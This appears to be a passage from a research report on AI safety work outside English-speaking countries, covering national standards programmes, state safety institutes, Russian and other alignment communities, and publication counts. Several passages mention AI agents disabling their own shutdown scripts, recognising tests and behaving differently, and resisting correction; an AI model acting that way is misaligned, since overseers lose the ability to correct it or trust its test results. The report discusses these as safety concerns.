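Standards also take a long time. According to Oiwa (2026), *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* ("Work on AI safety"), deep learning took off in 2012, its risks became apparent around 2019, and an international technical report on functional safety and AI followed in about 2024. Generative AI's risks became apparent a year or two after it took off, and Oiwa marks the date of its standards with question marks. AIST's staff describe having to chase the technology desperately, adding to and rewriting the 2025 guideline as new developments overtook their drafts.

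### What the national programmes produced

**Germany.** KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led the project's 24 partners, which included BMW, Bosch, Continental and several universities and research institutes. They aimed to develop a way to argue that the AI functions in highly automated cars are safe, by finding weaknesses, measuring them and reducing their effects.

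Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) describes the project's central result as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. Fraunhofer IAIS was the project's scientific coordinator, so it is assessing its own work. The partners planned to take their results to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. Agreement among competing manufacturers lets an assessor hold them all to similar expectations, but it doesn't establish that any particular car is safe.

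The government also supported the project to secure the German car industry's lead in automated driving. A later project, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, again uses pedestrian detection and works through three cases of increasing complexity. Its engineers still struggle to prove safety, partly because surroundings change and AI keeps developing. The reuse of pedestrian detection suggests that the first project provided a framework that engineers still had to make work in practice.

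**France.** Confiance.ai (*confiance* means "trust") began in 2021 and covered more industries. Researchers and companies spent most of the first year reviewing existing research and tools, then worked on industrial problems, including object detection for cars, automatic aircraft landing, predictive maintenance and the inspection of manufactured parts. They produced an end-to-end engineering method, more than 130 guidelines and about 50 tools, and tried them on over a dozen industrial cases.

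IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes the programme's result as a "digital common good" with many open-source components. IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute, presents the programme as a way to keep French companies competitive as well as to make critical systems trustworthy. In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, the carmaker Renault complains that existing AI services don't last and are often far removed from what people know on the factory floor. It wanted tools for checking training data and the robustness of algorithms.

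According to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai, a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, the programme ended in September 2024, and its members decided to maintain the results, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe. The number of guidelines and tools is a poor measure of accidents prevented. A better measure would be how many companies still use them several years later, and whether assessors accept the resulting evidence.

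**Japan.** AIST has worked on AI quality since about 2015. In 2018 it set up a committee with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten companies, which has met almost weekly since. The page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists a first edition from June 2020 and a fourth from December 2023.

The guideline divides quality into three layers. The English second edition, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), illustrates them with a self-driving car:

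- Quality in use: the car avoids collisions in all the conditions in which people may drive it.
- External quality: the part that recognises objects does so correctly in every expected kind of weather and at every time of day.
- Internal quality: the training data cover all those conditions.

Developers work down the list when they set goals and back up when they collect evidence. The guideline has nine internal qualities, from problem analysis to the model's stability and its upkeep after release. It defines seven levels of strictness for safety. According to Oiwa, four of them roughly correspond to levels in existing functional safety standards, so a factory that already uses those standards has a way to fit AI into them.

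The guideline is voluntary but influential. According to slides published by the Cabinet Office (2025), most of the concrete advice in the government's AI guidelines for businesses quotes AIST's work. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency also draws on it in guidance for industrial plants. One plant owner's concerns show why such guidance is needed. The owner wouldn't trust AI with important facilities because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough, and thought the unimportant ones might not need inspecting at all.

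South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state body, has concentrated on international standards. It has promoted one for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and another for a label that would summarise an AI product's trustworthiness, much as a food label lists nutrients. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards organisation, offers voluntary certification of AI products' trustworthiness. This work is closer to quality certification than to research on whether an advanced system would resist correction.

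### The new state institutes

In February 2024, Japan became one of the first countries after Britain to create an AI safety institute, placing it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the original British and American institutes. All three were technical government bodies that focused on testing advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The Japanese institute can therefore publish test results showing that a model is dangerous to use, but it can't take the model off the market.

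Japan's AI Safety Institute is also small. A Cabinet Office comparison lists 31 staff, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, against roughly 200 at the British institute, about 90 of them specialists. The economy ministry (METI)'s *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* ("Promoting a fundamental strengthening of the AI Safety Institute", January 2026) says that weak staffing and funding had left the institute unable to do enough on safety and security, while companies were rapidly adopting agents and AI that controls physical machines.

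Much of the institute's published work helps others carry out tests. It has issued a guide to what evaluators should look at and another on red teaming. In the year to March 2026 it expanded both and released an open-source testing tool with datasets, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）* ("AISI's activities in fiscal 2025"). A small institute can help many companies this way, but a company that uses the tool on its own product has an interest in a good result.

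The institute has also made contact with frontier AI developers. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information on evaluating models and to develop tools for measuring their abilities and risks, according to Cabinet Office slides. A company that only buys access to a model would struggle to get that kind of cooperation.

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. Its full French name uses *sécurité* rather than *sûreté*, and the government office responsible for defence and national security leads it. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing existing organisations together. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the national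 testing laboratory LNE. France created no new legal entity, so INESIA depends on its members' staff and powers.

At least one member had plenty of relevant experience. LNE (2025) reports that it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Nearly all of that work came before INESIA existed, so it shows that France already had skilled testers, but not how much testing of frontier models the new institute has added.

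South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 and placed it within ETRI, which was already working on AI standards. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and leaves enforcement to the science ministry. The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks from systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, a duty that AIST's readers lack the power to impose on them.

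In October 2026 the South Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop. About 30 people attended over two days, as Akinai (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* ("Japanese and South Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting"). The Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluation and multimodal red teaming, which tests systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

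Germany had no AI safety institute in October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues listed seven jurisdictions with one. South Korea was also missing from the list but opened its institute a month later. The European Union's AI Office oversees German developers of general-purpose models. It has a safety unit and, unlike the first institutes, regulates the market. When AIST compared official documents on AI quality and safety from Japan, the United States and Europe, it used Fraunhofer's work to represent Germany. This was reasonable, but Fraunhofer is a research organisation whose institutes also take part in the projects that industry wants to use as evidence.

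### Did the institutes bring in loss of control?

AIST's 2025 guideline shows how product engineers handled the idea. It takes 13 risks from the May 2024 edition of the international report on AI safety and sorts them according to what a developer can do:

- It mostly sets aside four kinds of malicious use, because a voluntary guideline has no force over people with bad intentions.
- It concentrates on four risks that a single system can cause: product faults, unfairness, and violations of privacy and copyright.
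- It discusses the other five only in general terms, as effects of AI's spread through society. These are disruption to jobs, global inequality, market concentration, environmental damage and loss of control.

The international report classed loss of control as a malfunction. AIST moved it into the same group as unemployment and pollution, which left product engineers with nothing to test. This choice was more defensible in May 2025, when agents were less capable. It looks wrong for the cases TC260 described in 2026, because a single agent that disables its own shutdown script is a faulty system regardless of what happens in the rest of society.

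The first guides from Japan's safety institute, AISI Japan, have the same limits. According to AIST, they share the focus of AIST's own guideline on how a system built on a language model can directly affect its end users. AISI Japan's *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) has an appendix on AIST's machine-learning guideline. Its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) ("AI safety annual report 2025") groups activities under four main headings, which are evaluation methods, standards, international cooperation and wider use in industry and society.

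Meanwhile, people who had worked on quality began to work under the name of safety. AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) ("Multimodal AI quality management guideline") comes from the committee AIST formed in 2018, which was by then working under a state contract to strengthen "AI safety". Oiwa's job title includes AI safety and partnership with the safety institute.

Governments also hope that safety work will persuade more people to use AI. In March 2026 a Cabinet Office official opened a talk to one of the institute's working groups, *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations of AISI", Saito 2026), with figures showing that only 27% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 81% in China. LNE likewise links INESIA's work to the public trust it considers necessary for wide adoption. A body expected to encourage adoption can still test honestly, but it has more reason to certify useful products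 than to investigate whether some models are too dangerous to build.

The institutes also introduced red teaming of language models and direct contact with frontier developers, neither of which a car manufacturer's safety department would have needed. But the new concern was mostly with misuse and attacks. Japan's draft revision of its national AI plan in June 2026 stressed cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). France put its institute under national security officials from the start.

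Loss of control is starting to appear in the quality engineers' own research. In 2025, Oiwa described in *先端AIの品質マネジメントについての今後の展望* ("Future prospects for quality management of advanced AI") how attention had moved from philosophy to engineering around 2020, as people looked for technical ways to keep AI in check. A year later he remarked that ChatGPT had turned AI back into something unfathomable. AIST now has an outlook on risks over the next five to ten years, with 15 research topics, including detecting and suppressing behaviour outside a system's intended scope and getting AI to recognise when it should defer a judgement. One of the outlook's key points is the need to prepare for a world in which many separate agents interfere with one another.

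Product engineers can usefully treat these topics as requirements to test. AIST's guideline already includes controllability, human intervention and fail-safe behaviour among the qualities a system should have. "The agent stops when its operator tells it to" could be a requirement with test conditions and a permitted failure rate. But the calculation for the pedestrian detector assumed that the tests were typical of real use. If an agent can recognise a test and behave differently, 30,000 successful shutdowns would justify less confidence than 30,000 pedestrians safely detected.

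## Safety as control of advanced AI outside the English-speaking world

A smaller group of people sees an agent that won't let its operator switch it off as the central problem of AI safety. They expect developers to build systems more capable than people, and they argue that such a system would tend to resist correction whatever its goal, because it can't achieve the goal once it is shut down. Tests on weaker systems may not show whether a stronger one would resist. Developers can only observe how an AI behaves before it is powerful enough to take control, so their theory of what it will do afterward has to be right the first time.

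Outside English-speaking countries, volunteers and small non-profits have done the most to spread this view, usually by translating or teaching English texts. Russian speakers were among the first to do so.

### Turchin's translations and writing

Alexey Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and was active in the Russian Transhumanist Movement, whose members hope to extend human abilities through technology. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* lists five English texts that he translated into Russian, including an early essay on AI and global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a paper on human extinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky is an American writer who co-founded MIRI and popularised "friendly AI", the term that the Russian Academy of Sciences mentioned in 2021.

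Turchin's own book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, came out in Russian in 2008 with a contribution by Bostrom, which his Oxford institute listed in English as *Parenthetical Word* (Bostrom, 2008). The Russian was presumably вводное слово, which can mean opening remarks but is also the grammatical term for a parenthetical word.

Turchin treats AI as one danger among many. His *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* covers proposals ranging from friendly AI to a colony on Mars. Turchin (2019) summarises the article's Plan A as preventing a catastrophe and its Plan B as surviving one. He suggests judging each measure by how likely it is to succeed, whether it will be ready in time, what else the money could have funded, and what risks it creates.

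The scheme is useful for comparing measures, but Plan B helps much less against AI than against other dangers. Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time. A shelter that saves its occupants in half of those cases cuts the risk of extinction to 5%. That might be realistic for a pandemic, since a virus doesn't search for survivors. An AI trying to eliminate people could search for them, and if the shelter worked in only one case in 50, the risk would be 9.8%. People who worry mainly about advanced AI therefore put nearly all their effort into Plan A.

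In 2019 Turchin started an English-language newsletter about Russia. The *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2019* (2019) argues that the country combines advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk, while most work on preventing global catastrophes takes place in the West. Good policies in Britain or the United States may not help if an accident happens elsewhere. Turchin also reported that Sberbank, the state-owned bank, had said AI could be humanity's last invention and had invited Bostrom to its conference. He published the *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2021* (avturchin, 2021) in September of that year.

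### Could a radio signal carry a hostile AI?

Turchin's most unusual argument concerns SETI, the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. It runs as follows:

1. An older civilisation develops "seed AI", a program that can improve itself.
2. Someone there broadcasts the program by radio, which is much cheaper than sending ships.
3. The message opens with video. Markers at the end of each line and picture, as in old television signals, let the receivers work out how to display it.
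4. The video teaches them the senders' language and promises great benefits if they run the code.
5. They run it, and the program eliminates them.

Turchin later added that expansionist civilisations would have a reason to broadcast as loudly as any spammer. This makes the argument stronger than it first looks, because hostile senders could be rare while their messages are still common among those received. Nobody knows how many more listeners hostile broadcasts would reach, but suppose one sending civilisation in 100 is hostile and its broadcasts reach 1,000 times as many listeners as a friendly one's. There would be 1,000 hostile messages received for every 99 friendly ones, so about 91% of received messages would be dangerous. If the hostile broadcasts reached only ten times as many listeners, the share would be about 9%.

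People could study the message without running it, but that would take remarkable discipline, since anyone with a suitable antenna could record the signal. If 50 groups had the code and each independently had a 95% chance of not running it, the chance that none of them would run it is only about 8%.

The argument is weaker at the start and gives little reason to worry about radio telescopes. Astronomers have searched for more than 60 years without confirming any such signal. A civilisation whose computers could run an alien seed AI is also probably close to building its own, so people on Earth face a more immediate danger.

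Still, the scenario isolates the problem of control quite well. The receivers have a program more capable than they are, can't read its goals from its code, and have only the sender's promise that it's friendly. A developer who downloads an open model from an unknown source faces a milder version of the same problem.

### LessWrong in Russian

In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, an English-language forum on clear thinking and the dangers of AI. Turchin helped organise some of the first Russian meetings in 2011 and 2012. From 2013 the Moscow group met in the offices of the technology company Yandex, where one of the group's members worked. Attendance grew from 8–10 people to as many as 50 by mid-2014.

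In September 2015 that member opened a permanent venue called Kocherga ("poker", after the one that Wittgenstein is supposed to have brandished at Karl Popper). He paid for it largely with the proceeds of his Yandex stock options. Visitors paid by the minute and got tea, biscuits and events for free. *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, his report from 2018, gives the size of the community at around its peak:

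- 40–50 public events a month in Moscow, and regular meetings in St Petersburg and Yekaterinburg;
- more than 1,500 registered members in an online chat, of whom about 50 posted in a given week;
- a few hundred translated essays on LessWrong.ru, which had about 800 visitors a day.

Most of the events were about reasoning, with sessions on probability, planning and how to discuss beliefs without quarrelling, so these counts don't show how many people were researching safety. In 2016 a smaller group tried to start a Russian branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, but the team of five or six fell apart for lack of time and a shared plan. According to Kocherga's founder, those who put AI safety first mostly wanted to study mathematics or computer science and eventually leave to work somewhere like MIRI. Some of the community's most committed members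 were therefore hoping to leave Russia years before the war.

### The novel and the olympiad winners

Mikhail Samin reached far more people with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel about a Harry who investigates magic scientifically. Samin launched a crowdfunding campaign to print it in Russian, which he describes as the most successful in Russian history. It paid for 21,000 three-volume copies, or 63,000 books.

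Most copies went to people who had backed the campaign, and more than 2,000 went to libraries. From December 2022, Samin's team also sent the novel to students who had won Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computing and the sciences. About 1,500 students and former students received it, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The team later offered 1,700 winners a Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and shipped 173 copies in the first few days.

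Samin believes that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety came to it through the novel, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. Teenagers who enjoy a long novel about the scientific method might have found the subject anyway, so he would need to compare readers with similar students who never received a copy. One past medallist credits the novel with part of his own move into AI safety, while another sees no value in giving it to potential researchers. Samin admits that for a long time nobody followed up with the winners, except to send one email about a fellowship that a couple of them won. The project has therefore produced little evidence about the students' careers.

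### After February 2022

Kocherga closed its rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic and moved online. Its founder left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the project mostly ended. He shut the remaining chats around 2024.

Other members left as well. *I left Russia on March 8* describes a LessWrong user's move to Bishkek, in Kyrgyzstan, with a toddler. Border guards asked why the family's holiday was so long, and some travellers said the guards had read their messages. *Let Russians go abroad*, an appeal to Western governments from the same year, describes a Russian machine-learning researcher who lost a grant for AI safety work because of sanctions. Emigrants also had trouble accessing their savings, since Russia had restricted transfers abroad and limited the cash they could carry to $10,000.

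Samin organised protests and election monitoring in Russia, and he thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he returned. He now runs two non-profits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which explain the danger of advanced AI to the public and policymakers.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the members who emigrated, but the community is certainly more scattered. EA Forum's *Russian-speaking EA community* describes an online group with participants from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and elsewhere. An office for safety researchers in Serbia uses Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page to advertise the country's favourable visa rules for Russians and others.

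Yet organised teaching in Moscow continues. Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement* describes the hub's seventh AI safety course, which is free, taught in Russian, and runs from March to June 2026. The hub expects 100–150 participants, online and in person. They spend five weeks learning how to test models and five weeks on a project with a mentor. The exercises mainly use Inspect, an open-source testing library from the British AI Security Institute, whereas ISP RAS hopes to replace such foreign tools.

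Monoid's head, who posts on LessWrong as meriton, also does independent research on AI safety theory. In December 2025 the hub held a winter solstice evening on human values as what a "good" strong AI should be aligned with. Russian officials also want AI to respect values, but they refer to those listed in a presidential decree.

### Alignment at Russian institutes

Russian institutes now publish on alignment, but they usually treat it as a way to make current models more useful or secure. In 2024, a team at the Russian bank T-Bank published a method for training models on people's preferences and used "alignment" in the paper's title.

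Oleg Rogov heads the Safe AI Lab at AIRI, an AI research institute in Moscow. Startup Village's page *Oleg Rogov* describes him as an expert in the overlap between AI and information security. In 2025 Rogov and colleagues from AIRI and Skoltech used sparse autoencoders to study how a language model reasons. These tools break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Researchers who worry about loss of control use the same technique, so the work could help them whether or not that was the intention.

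There is a similar overlap in teaching. HSE University, a leading Russian university, has a course on the security of language models that covers malicious prompts, attacks on agents and threat modelling. Its section on defences includes alignment, sparse autoencoders and "Technical AI Safety", which the syllabus leaves in English. A student would learn much of what an alignment researcher needs, but the course presents it as protection against attackers.

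Policy specialists discuss loss of control more directly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), from the Russian policy institute PIR Center, reports on a seminar there at which Yulia Tseshkovskaya warned that a superintelligence might misinterpret the goals people gave it or develop intermediate goals that conflict with human values. She divided experts into "doomers", centrists who want controlled development, and optimists who think the fears are overstated.

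### France, Japan and Latin America

Groups elsewhere mostly started later than the Russian one, but several have closer ties to universities.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit, began in Paris in 2024. Its staff teach AI safety at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective institutions, and produce a free textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. They have also built a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, and they campaign for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. CeSIA is independent of INESIA, the state institute, whose name also includes *sécurité*.

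Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) was founded in 2023 by established researchers, including people from the state-funded institute RIKEN and the company Araya. It holds seminars to connect Japanese researchers with alignment work abroad. Its Japanese name uses a transliteration of "alignment", much as the state AI safety institute's name does with "safety".

Latin American groups have concentrated on students. Condor Camp, which began in 2022, looks for talented Brazilian undergraduates who might work on AI and other extreme risks. In Argentina, students at the University of Buenos Aires have formed a safety group. In 2023, one of Condor Camp's organisers said that the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had removed a major source of money, and that some projects had stopped because their staff had families to support and couldn't wait for new funding. The organiser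 also said that professors in Brazil, India and Mexico were warning students that the field resembled a doomsday cult.

The organiser also knew of people who found the safety arguments convincing, went abroad to train and ended up making AI more capable. Others might have found international opportunities without a local group. A programme that counts only the students it sends abroad would record both groups as successes.

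### Is translation worth the effort?

Much of these groups' work depends on the assumption that people need the arguments in their own language. LessWrong users have disputed this for years.

The sceptics say anyone able to contribute to the research already reads English. Their best example comes from Slovakia, where a volunteer translated the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. People shared the translation on social networks, but it apparently brought in nobody. The handful of Slovaks who had come to a meeting had all found the community online and hadn't read the translation. The volunteer had much more success translating software, and suggested that texts for bright children might be an exception.

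Supporters answer that people who can read English at work may still prefer their own language in the evening, when they may be most open to a new idea. They add that officials and the general public may never open an English forum, so they depend on local journalists and experts to decide which foreign ideas deserve attention.

Machine translation has made alignment writing much cheaper to translate. In 2025 a LessWrong user asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate alignment articles into Dutch in the style of a skilled science journalist. A colleague fluent in Dutch found some problems but was broadly satisfied. One reader suggested translating the text back into English to see what had changed, but noted that this would make the translation look better than it was, because the model had probably seen the originals in training. Dutch is also so close to English that success in Dutch is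 weak evidence that the model would translate well into Russian or Japanese.

Translation mistakes can change the meaning of a text without making it look wrong. One Russian-speaking reader criticised an AI developer for promising a two-week pause in training, but the English original described a pause that had already happened. The Russian version was apparently unedited machine translation.

Human translators have trouble too, especially where Russian has no established term. If they leave a phrase like "taboo tradeoff" in English, only readers who know English can even partly guess what it means. The official Russian press page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* translates alignment as согласование ИИ, roughly "bringing AI into agreement". A Russian student who knew that phrase could find the field that the translation in Avetisyan's lecture obscured. The page leaves the book's endorsements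 in English, so officials who don't read English would miss the praise from former American security officials, which might impress them most.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, partly because the two sides are thinking of different readers. The Slovak case is a single failure in a country of about five million people, and it is not evidence about officials. LessWrong.ru's 800 daily visitors in 2018 show that Russians wanted to read such texts in their own language, but not that any of them changed careers. Monoid's expected enrolment is better evidence of interest among people with technical skills, although they may read English well and prefer to study in Russian. Its organisers could find out by asking the next applicants which text first interested them in AI safety and in which language they read it.

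## What publication records show and what they miss

The most detailed international count of AI safety research ranks the United States well ahead of every other country and leaves Russia out of the top ten. Perhaps few Russians do this work, or perhaps the count misses many who publish in Russian or call the subject something else. The same uncertainty applies to China, Japan and other countries. Bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting publications, authors and citations, can resolve part of it, but the results depend heavily on what each count includes.

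The count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Georgetown research centre CSET. It covers only English-language articles and uses a broad definition of safety.

### How ETO finds safety articles

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with as few harmful side effects as possible. The definition includes work on robustness to adversarial attacks, explaining a model's answers, bias, alignment, and monitoring and control. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, philosophical arguments about fairness, the use of AI to detect break-ins, and most work on privacy. ETO's totals therefore combine research on accidents, attacks on a model and loss of control.

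To apply this definition to many articles, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles into categories. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers labeled 256 of them again without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 75%. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on particular words or dates, used them to label a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels.

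In testing, the classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research were correctly marked. At those rates, if it marked 1,000 articles, about 731 would be correct and the true total would be about 916 (731 / 0.798), so the false positives and the missed articles nearly cancel out.

The classifier's errors may not cancel out for every country. If Russian authors tend to write "trusted" or "secure" instead of terms the classifier recognizes, such as "robust" or "aligned", it will miss more of their work. ETO gives no error rates by country, so readers can't correct for this.

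An article counts once for each country in which an author's organisation is based. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website that publishes the figures, gives the example of an article with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo. That article adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total. An article by a Russian engineer at a London company adds to the British total.

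An article counts as "English-language" if it has an English title or abstract, even if its text is in another language. Turdakov and colleagues wrote their 2022 overview of the trusted AI centre in Russian, but the journal supplied an English title and abstract and also published a translation. The overview could therefore be counted. It could even be counted twice, because ETO has more trouble matching two versions of an article when their titles are in different languages.

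An article with neither an English title nor an English abstract can't be included. This probably affects Japan more than most countries, because Japanese is the second most common language for titles in ETO's collection of over 280 million articles, at 5%. The collection is also incomplete for China, because ETO has lost access to some journals published there, a loss it blames on Chinese policies.

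### The figures for 2019–2024

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |
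| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 |

China, Germany, France, Italy and Japan together have 12,497 articles, more than the United States, although articles with authors in two of these countries are counted twice. So people outside the English-speaking world do a great deal of safety research in the broad sense, and much of it is in the count because they publish it in English. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 articles, second among all organisations to Carnegie Mellon, which has 646. The German car supplier Bosch is eighth among companies with 93, which fits the German emphasis on products that don't fail.

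The table shows less about smaller contributors. The ten countries' shares add up to 57%, so at least 43% of the articles come from other countries or from organisations that ETO couldn't assign to a country.

Comparisons over time are also risky. The American share of AI safety articles appears to have fallen rapidly. *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's report covering 2017–2022, put the share at 40% of about 30,000 articles. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put it at 30% of about 45,000, and the current share is 21%.

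But 30% of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles, and the current figure is 11,829. Between those two editions ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024, a year in which American output was 66% higher than in 2019, so the American total should have risen. A more likely explanation is that in October 2025 ETO changed how it identifies authors' organisations and countries. (China's share was 12% in all three editions, which may also hide changes that happened to offset each other.)

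### How many articles might be Russian?

Japan is tenth with 931 articles, so Russia has at most that many. Russia's share of all AI research narrows this down a little. Kotsemir (2024), in *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* ("Publication activity in AI"), counted AI papers in Scopus, a large commercial research database. Russia came 25th for 2021–2023, with about 2,200 papers, or 0.91% of the world total.

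Germany had 8,128 AI papers in the same ranking and has 2,588 safety articles in ETO's. Russia would have about 700 safety articles at Germany's ratio of safety articles to AI papers, about 300 at Japan's, and about 175 at China's. These are only rough guesses, because the two databases cover different years and use different methods. They suggest that Russia has a few hundred safety articles by ETO's definition, and that it is missing from the top ten mainly because it publishes relatively little AI research in international venues.

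### What Russian databases add

Most Russian academic writing on AI never reaches those venues. The Russian Science Citation Index, known by its Russian abbreviation РИНЦ (RINC), is a national database on the eLibrary website. It covers domestic journals, conference proceedings, dissertations and other documents. Four counts of Russian AI publications in 2021 show how much depends on the database:

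| What was counted | Publications in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading international journals and conferences | 251 |
| Papers in Scopus | 679 |
| Articles in journals in the Russian index | 1,905 |
| All types of document in the Russian index | 4,664 |

The first and third figures come from Melekh, Averyanov and Gurtov (2023), *О сравнительном анализе тематики научных публикаций в сфере искусственного интеллекта* ("On a comparative analysis of the subjects of research publications on AI"), which compares what Russians publish at home and abroad. The second is Kotsemir's, and the last comes from Lavrik (2024), *Анализ российского документопотока по теме «Искусственный интеллект» в XXI в.* ("Analysis of the Russian flow of documents on AI in the 21st century").

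Lavrik searched the index for искусственный интеллект ("artificial intelligence") and found that the annual total rose from 1,081 documents in 2016 to 8,066 in 2023. Not all of these documents are research, or even about AI. The most cited results included a textbook on cognitive linguistics. Two of the five journals with the most documents in 2023 were *Студенческий вестник* ("Student Herald") and *Молодой ученый* ("Young Scientist"), and only one of the five was on the state's list of journals recognised for higher degrees. The search could also miss a good paper that used only the term "neural networks".

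Melekh and colleagues also sorted articles by subject. Their "responsible AI" category covers ethics and philosophy, legal norms and безопасность (safety or security). It contains 422 of the 1,905 domestic journal articles (22%) and 34% of those in the highest-rated domestic journals, but none of the 901 papers that Russians published in leading international venues between 2017 and 2021.

Most of the domestic articles are probably not technical, so they don't show that Russians write about safety only in Russian. About 70% of the AI articles in the Russian index are in the social sciences, and 392 are in law. ETO's definition would exclude many of these articles, since it leaves out arguments about what ethical AI should be and tends to leave out public policy.

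The zero for international papers is also misleading. The machine learning category includes "interpretation, explanation", which ETO counts as safety, and a paper on attacks against image classifiers would presumably go under machine learning or computer vision. Melekh and colleagues were studying AI as a whole, so they had no need for a technical safety category.

Adding безопасность, which can mean "safety" or "security", to the search wouldn't solve the problem. Arutyunov (2020), in *Применение методов искусственного интеллекта для обеспечения информационной безопасности* ("Using AI methods to ensure information security"), used the Russian index to study research on AI as a tool for protecting information. Such articles contain both search terms, but many are about using AI to catch hackers rather than making AI safe.

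Conversely, a researcher looking for literature labelled "AI safety" could miss work on the subject. *Articles by keywords "Artificial intelligence"*, an index page from an information security journal in St Petersburg, lists articles on protecting models against backdoors and on poisoning attacks against federated learning. In federated learning, several organisations train a model without pooling their data. ETO's definition of AI safety would cover both the backdoor and the poisoning research.

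Nobody appears to have published a count of Russian articles on доверенный ИИ ("trusted AI") or adversarial attacks, or comparable counts based on Chinese or Japanese keywords. Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese papers was far below the average of 94 in ETO's figures, mainly because it covers only frontier AI. Concordia's count doesn't show how much Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

### What the 548 publications include

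Math-Net.Ru, a database run by the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow, looks more promising because it has an entry for the trusted AI centre. The entry, *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*, lists 162 people, 293 authors and 548 publications. If all 548 were about safety, this one Moscow centre would have more than half as many safety articles as Japan.

The entry has no filter by subject and doesn't define what counts as a centre publication. The centre's own figures are much lower, although they cover only the best venues. Turdakov and colleagues reported 9 papers at top-ranked conferences and 7 in journals in the top quarter of their field by October 2022, and Avetisyan reported a total of more than 70 by 2024. The 548 publications probably include everything in the database linked to the centre's staff and partners, some of whom are mathematicians who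 mostly work on other things.

### Nine papers under three definitions

The centre's 2022 overview cites nine research papers as results on attacks, interpretability and testing. These papers are a convenient sample for seeing how much definitions matter.

*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro that argues safety research ignores racism, can supply the narrow definition. It counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and puts robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class. ETO's written definition can serve as the middle one. The broad definition includes anything the centre presents as part of building trusted AI.

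| Subject of the paper | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Cert, the certificate for image classifiers | no | yes | yes |
| Interpretability methods and resistance to adversarial attacks | no | yes | yes |
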